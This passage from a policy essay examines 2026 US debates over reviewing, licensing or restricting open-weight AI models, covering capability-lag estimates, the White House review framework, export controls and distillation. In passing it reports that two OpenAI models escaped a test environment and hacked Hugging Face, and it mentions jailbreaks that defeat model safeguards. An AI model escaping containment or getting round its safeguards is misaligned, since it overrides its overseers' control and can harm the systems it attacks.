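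The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Epoch counted back from October, although Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from August gives GLM-5.3 a lag of four to five months, well within AISI's range. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had likewise grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3, because no better open model had appeared.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large gap in capability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber, but it scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, scored 57 percent. Closed models had improved very suddenly that April. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make the same jump, which they later did, according to the December results.

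### Nine months against four to seven

NTIA published its report nine months after President Biden asked for it. If testers found a dangerous cyber capability in a closed model, AISI's estimate suggests that an open-weight model would have it four to seven months later. A government that requested a report when testers found the capability, and worked at NTIA's pace, would receive the report two to five months after the open-weight model had the capability.

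The report would only be advice. Someone would then have to write a rule, and companies would need time to comply. BIS allowed four months for this in January 2025. Even if BIS wrote the rule immediately, it would take effect the next February, six to nine months after the capability had become freely available. Waiting for evidence, consulting on it and then restricting therefore cannot work at the 2024 pace. There would have been little time to spare even in 2025, when AISI's longest estimate was ten months.

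The comparison is a little unfair to NTIA, which was answering a broad question for the first time. Testing has become fast. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the hosted model and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. The report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. In May 2026, the leading companies agreed to give officials access to American closed models before release. This gives officials some extra time, because all these estimates are measured from the public release, which officials no longer have to wait for.

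Most of the delay comes from deciding what to do. A government that had already set its thresholds and secured its legal powers could perhaps test for a month, decide within another, and still have two to five months left by AISI's figures. By Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have about four days. But setting thresholds in advance would commit officials to restrictions before they had the evidence NTIA wanted to wait for.

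Blocking Ergo would have kept very little from the PLA, at least in general ability, because by Raschka's measure Ergo was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for four weeks. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models mainly as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before an open model can exploit them. Defenders can do a good deal of that work in four to seven months, whichever country the open model comes from.

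### How far to trust CAISI's figures

The developers' own results conflict with CAISI's. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI responded that V4 Pro looked better on the tests DeepSeek had reported than on others. V4 Pro was only a point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a public benchmark, but it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 percent on PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private in which models rewrite programs in another language.

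A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, so private tests are a sensible precaution. CAISI also said it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI also disagreed with Z.ai about GLM-5.2. Z.ai claimed the model was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

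Outsiders can't check a test they can't see, which weakens this defence. CAISI also belongs to a department whose head announced the first results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's later findings haven't always supported that message. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival, and that GLM-5.2 had withstood every publicly available hijacking attack CAISI tried. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of the same American model, though the two institutes work together closely.

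Small differences between scores are less reliable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. CAISI also found that using Z.ai's recommended instructions added between 5 and 10 percent to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. AISI did not make the special effort that a military laboratory would make to get the best out of the open models, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

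### The gain to a foreign army

In July 2024 NTIA called the marginal risk from foreign military use unknown. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 do not measure this risk. The evaluations compared Chinese models with American ones, of which only gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI tested the models as released, without training any on military material. None of its tasks resembles sorting intercepted messages or planning supplies, and its download counts don't identify the users.

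The cyber results come closest to measuring a military benefit, since armies do attack computer networks. They suggest that gpt-oss may briefly have been the better choice for a foreign hacking unit in 2025. They don't establish a military benefit, because they don't show whether such a unit relied on open models or whether a lead of five to ten points on two benchmarks made any difference against a defended network. CAISI's cost comparison is similarly limited because it used the developers' list prices. An army running secret work on its own machines needs processors, which export controls are meant to make scarce.

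Estimating the military gain is more naturally a job for the Pentagon, which reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces, or for the intelligence agencies, which may have done so in secret. But CAISI, which already downloads Chinese weights and runs them on its own servers, could do part of the work. It could fine-tune gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model on the same military text and compare their answers to the same questions. A first attempt would not need classified data, since the ChatBIT team found its 100,000 dialogues online.

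If the American model led by 50 points on CAISI's scale, it would solve about 57 percent of the tasks that the Chinese model solves half the time, and officials could argue about whether that lead matters. With a 400-point lead, it would solve 91 percent of those tasks, which would be much harder to dismiss.

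## The 2026 dispute over reviewing or restricting open weights

When the Trump administration intervened over advanced AI models in June 2026, its main worry was hacking. It announced a voluntary review for the most capable models, and ten days later its use of export controls made Anthropic switch off two closed models. In August, officials left American open-weight models out of the review. The year's tougher proposals were mostly about Chinese companies, either because they copy closed American models or because Americans use the models they publish.

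### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

In his executive order of June 2, Trump gave officials 60 days to design the review. According to the White House's text, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is good enough at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before giving access to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

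The idea is to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find a serious flaw in software that a water company uses, a month's notice may give the software's maker time to fix it and the water company time to install the fix before criminals can use the model. Trump also ordered a clearing house in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would look for software flaws and coordinate repairs.

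The order does not limit this to closed models. An open-weight developer could give the model first to officials, then to the trusted partners, and then publish the weights. Early access would arguably be more useful for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights after publication if the testers missed something.

The order does not authorise mandatory licences, but it left the existing powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intact. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. An article in Lawfare gives the stated reason as a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards, and calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. (BIS had dropped its January 2025 control on closed weights before anyone had to comply.)

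An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the letter BIS sent Anthropic as an "is informed" requirement under Part 744 of the export regulations. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without writing a general rule. Anthropic received its letter in secret and without warning, and the public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

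The letter worked because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls. If the company had published Mythos 5's weights, it could not have shut off access to them, and BIS would have had no power over the files, because the export regulations don't cover published software. It is less clear whether BIS could send such a letter to a developer that was about to publish. The regulations would presumably still cover the unpublished weights, but the developer could argue that publishing them would end that coverage.

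The administration lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The tests don't support this argument if "elsewhere" means Chinese open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the letter and advertised it as a model anyone could download across any border, but CAISI rated its cyber ability as similar to that of an American model from February. AISI found no open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 until it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro late in the year. Keeping Mythos 5 offline could therefore have delayed a hacker who relied on Chinese weights by several months. A better objection to the restriction is that it also took the model away from American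 companies and allies who were using it to defend themselves.

### How open models came to be exempt

On August 4, just after the 60 days ran out, officials showed the finished framework to staff from the leading AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log everyone who does.

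The framework's definition excludes open models. Under a separate clause, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. That clause alone would still have allowed a review before release, when a review is most useful, but the definition rules this out.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it even with their closed models. Because the review is voluntary, open-weight developers could have skipped it anyway, but the exemption means they are not expected to take part. Industry executives told the newspaper that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. A company like Nvidia, which publishes its weights, does not run that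 risk.

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption, so outside observers have had to infer them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials want more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones, which would fit the Action Plan. Ramkumar saw the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation.

Lobbying may have helped. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and is a leading American publisher of weights, so it had much to gain. But the administration already supported open models, and the meetings alone don't establish that Huang changed anyone's mind.

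The most developed defence came from a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026). It argues that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting them through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. The models do differ in these ways, but the difference supports testing open models earlier and longer. A company can add safeguards to a closed model if it discovers a problem after release, as Anthropic did in June, but it has to find problems in an open model before publishing the weights.

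A more convincing reason is that no American open model was near the frontier. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on one index of general ability, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. Officials would have learned very little about new dangers from reviewing Nemotron. This argument, like a similar one BIS made in January 2025, no longer holds once an American company releases the weights of a better model.

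Officials seem to be aware of this. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that they told companies the exemption was only current policy and that they were considering extending the framework to open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, likewise cites unnamed sources who thought exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. But if officials wait to review an open model until it shows frontier abilities in public, its weights will already have been released.

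The White House was not asking American open-weight developers for even the two-week testing delay that Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3 in August.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House kept the framework from the public. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only the companies that might take part would know the details. Critics on both left and right objected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. On September 9, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework.

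The secrecy of the review framework affects even companies exempt from the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the administration extended the review to them, these developers would have to meet standards they had never seen, while OpenAI and Google would have had months to prepare.

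By early December there was no public sign that officials had extended the testing framework to the exempted models, so the exemption probably still held, though the evidence is mostly press reporting from August. The framework's text was still secret, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

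The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is public but doesn't appear to change anything for open weights. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord in some detail and mentions no provision on open weights. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to report to an independent committee of the board. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire the auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

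Meta and Nvidia both signed, so the accord could in principle cover models whose weights they plan to publish. An auditor could check what tests Meta ran before releasing a model and whether anyone acted on the results. But the companies promised to monitor models in deployment, and Meta can't monitor a model that runs on other people's machines. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

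### The turn towards distillation

Congress and the security agencies put much of their effort into a different problem, Chinese companies training models on the outputs of closed American ones. In April a House committee approved H.R. 8283, a bill against this kind of distillation, by 43 votes to 0. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

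Distillation is cheap compared with what it saves. DeepSeek trained the six small models it released alongside R1 on about 800,000 examples. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, a company could buy all four billion tokens from an American competitor for about $40,000, assuming a plausible hosted-model price of ten dollars per million tokens. The hard part is avoiding notice by spreading the questions over many accounts and hiding where they come from.

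Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

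Measures against distillation protect closed models but can do little for a model with public weights, because its developer has already released more than distillation could extract. Anyone with the files can query the model as often as they like, without an account that the developer could close. They can also read the exact probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is more useful for training a smaller model than the finished text. A member of Congress can therefore vote to punish distillation and still support Meta's right to publish, so the unanimous vote in April doesn't show how the committee would vote on a licence for open weights.

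If the measures against distillation work, however, they could make the decision about American weights harder, because they would raise the marginal risk of publishing them. Chinese developers who depend on copying closed American models would fall further behind. An American open model near the frontier would then offer the PLA more that it couldn't get at home, which would weaken the argument that China already has equivalents.

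Fear of distillation is also part of the reason the leading American laboratories don't release the weights of even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's October policy brief *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

### Two kinds of restriction

"Restricting open models" can mean stopping American developers from publishing weights or stopping Americans from using Chinese models. Only the first would keep American technology from foreign militaries. The second is meant to protect American users from hidden flaws or censorship, and would also protect American developers from cheap competition.

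In 2026 officials talked more openly about restricting Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington was weighing a ban on them in July, when Huang's Nvidia and 24 other companies published their letter in favour of open weights. The only two hints of action on American releases were vaguer. Mitchell reported that the review might be extended, and a White House official told Semafor that further executive action on open models was possible.

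In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect "digital sovereignty", a country's control over its own technology. Their answers differ for the two kinds of ban.

A ban on Chinese models could probably stop federal agencies, their contractors and American cloud companies from offering or using them, but it could hardly stop a start-up from running files it had already downloaded. Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model in June, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Perplexity had retrained R1 in 2025 to remove its censorship. A ban that covered these derived models would require a way to trace what a model was built from, while one that excluded them would be easy to avoid by slightly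 retraining and renaming a Chinese model.

A ban on publishing American weights would be easier to enforce, because only a few companies can train models that raise serious concerns and all of them have American offices, but it would face legal difficulties. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. When American courts have allowed officials to license speech, they have generally required short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A 30-day limit like the one in the June order might meet the deadline requirement, but a classified threshold would make court review harder, since a company would struggle to challenge a refusal based on a test it wasn't allowed to see.

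| Measure | Whose models it concerns | What it would do to the PLA's access to American open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the voluntary review to open models | American, open | Nothing, unless the developer chose to delay or hold back a model |
| A licence to publish | American, open | Could delay or prevent access to new models |
| Action against distillation | American, closed | Nothing |
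| A ban on using Chinese models | Chinese, open | Nothing |
| The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | American, both kinds | Would increase it, up to whatever the risk evaluations allowed |

### The arguments for publishing

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is dated July 24. It initially had the backing of 25 companies, according to Combs (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*. By August, more than 200 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI.

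The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that publication carries "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. They ask policymakers to provide computing power and shared training data and to avoid "premature restrictions".

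They also point out that being closed doesn't make a model safe. Fresh evidence came in late July, when OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Mitchell cites a Hugging Face analysis that counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between July 9 and 13. But the incident supports the other side at least as well. It showed what such models can do on the open internet, and OpenAI could stop them because it held the weights.

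The letter, the largest public statement in favour of open weights, never mentions China or foreign armies. Those subjects may have seemed outside its scope, but without them the letter does not address the question NTIA called unknown in 2024.

Others argued from competition with China. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, saying that China gives away the weights, sells the products around them, and leaves customers dependent. This is a more specific account of influence than the Action Plan gave. A ministry can run Qwen without paying Alibaba anything, but it may then find it easiest to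 rent Alibaba's servers and buy support from its engineers. On this view, the influence comes from the services, so an American company that published weights without selling related products or services would gain much less influence.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues on safety grounds that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most capable open models are Chinese and users can often remove their safeguards easily. Safer models would help users who run them unmodified, but they wouldn't stop an army from removing the safeguards unless researchers find protections that survive fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to attack a network could also still use a less safe Chinese model.

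In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, naming lower AI costs among the benefits across industry sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The cost argument applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones, and perhaps more, since the Chinese ones are often better and cheap to run. It therefore counts most directly against a ban on use. It is relevant to American releases only if American open models are good enough that businesses would miss them.

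### Laboratories, chokepoints and a proposed trade

OpenAI signed the industry letter but keeps its best models closed. These positions are consistent, because a company can want the freedom to publish some weights and choose not to publish others. In 2024, OpenAI told NTIA that hosting a model lets a company detect and cut off state hackers, and that the government should strengthen defences because advanced capabilities would spread anyway.

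Anthropic did not sign the letter, but that doesn't mean it wants a ban. The clearest sign of its concerns is its analysis of GLM-5.3, which found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards most of the time. Anthropic was describing a danger from Chinese weights that are already public, which no American rule about publication could reduce. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, since every business that runs an open model might otherwise have paid them.

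According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading laboratories have been asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour. Competition law makes rival companies wary of working together, and the laboratories want protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese firms. The Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming the protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

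The schedule is meant to make American open releases more predictable. They have been occasional and voluntary, so a developer choosing a model to build on can't count on a successor, whereas Chinese companies have kept publishing open models. The proposal would also require American open models to pass a test before release, which the White House framework does not.

How well this would deal with military use depends on what the evaluators test for. A test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would miss a model that was much better than any Chinese one at sorting intercepted messages. A fixed schedule could also be awkward if the American lead grew, because laboratories would have promised to release a model without knowing how far ahead of Chinese models it would be. The evaluators could handle both cases by comparing each model with the best Chinese one available that month.

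Khawam argues in Lawfare for export controls at the right chokepoints, and the events of 2026 illustrate some possible ones. A hosted service is one, as the government showed in June when it cut off Anthropic customers, allies as well as adversaries. The chips needed to run a model are another, even after its weights are published. The moment just before publication might be a third, but the White House chose not to intervene then.

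An August article in Just Security is more sceptical. It argues that export controls can gain time and still impose real burdens in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but can't determine who leads in AI once open weights and the people who adapt them have spread innovation around the world. That seems right about leadership, but a control meant to deny an army a particular hacking tool has a smaller aim, and a delay of a few months may be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

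### Whether the reasons of 2024 and 2025 still hold

In 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models, mainly because it lacked evidence. That evidence now exists for cyber capability. Governments have measured what open models can do, and these models can seriously help an attacker. Armies and intelligence services attack networks, so this is a much more direct military use than a chatbot that answers questions about American laboratories.

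They can still say that American open weights add little to the PLA's options, and this looks true of every American model published by early December. The PLA could already download a better model from Moonshot. It could presumably also ask a Chinese company for an unpublished model, which no government outside China can do.

In January 2025, BIS relied on the claim that open models are weaker than closed ones. That is still true, but it is less reassuring now. At the time, an open model half a year behind the frontier could give hackers only modest help. By late 2026, a model that far behind could break into simulated company networks on its own. The size of the gap indicates how long defenders have to prepare, but not whether the weaker model is safe to publish.

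The defensive argument in the industry letter supports a delay better than it supports immediate publication. If a company offers a new model to defenders first and publishes it six months later, defenders can find and fix many flaws before attackers get the same tool. If it publishes on the first day, both get the model at once, and attackers may move faster because they need only one unfixed flaw. A hospital that updates its software once a year would be exposed either way. The June order was designed to provide this kind of head start, so it is odd that open models, whose release nobody can reverse, are excluded.

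China is less certain to keep supplying substitutes than it was in 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraging openness also called for security and "controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with these other aims. In October Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS took them as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long embrace of open models, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* links the change to "AI sovereignty". If Beijing restricts releases, allies and other countries that have built on Chinese models would keep the weights they have but might get no new ones. They would then need an American supplier or one of their own.

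Such a change would strengthen the argument that American open models serve allies. It would also increase the security risk, mainly from countries other than China. Iran and North Korea might lose access to new Chinese models, and an American open model that adds almost nothing to their options today could then become the best one they can get.
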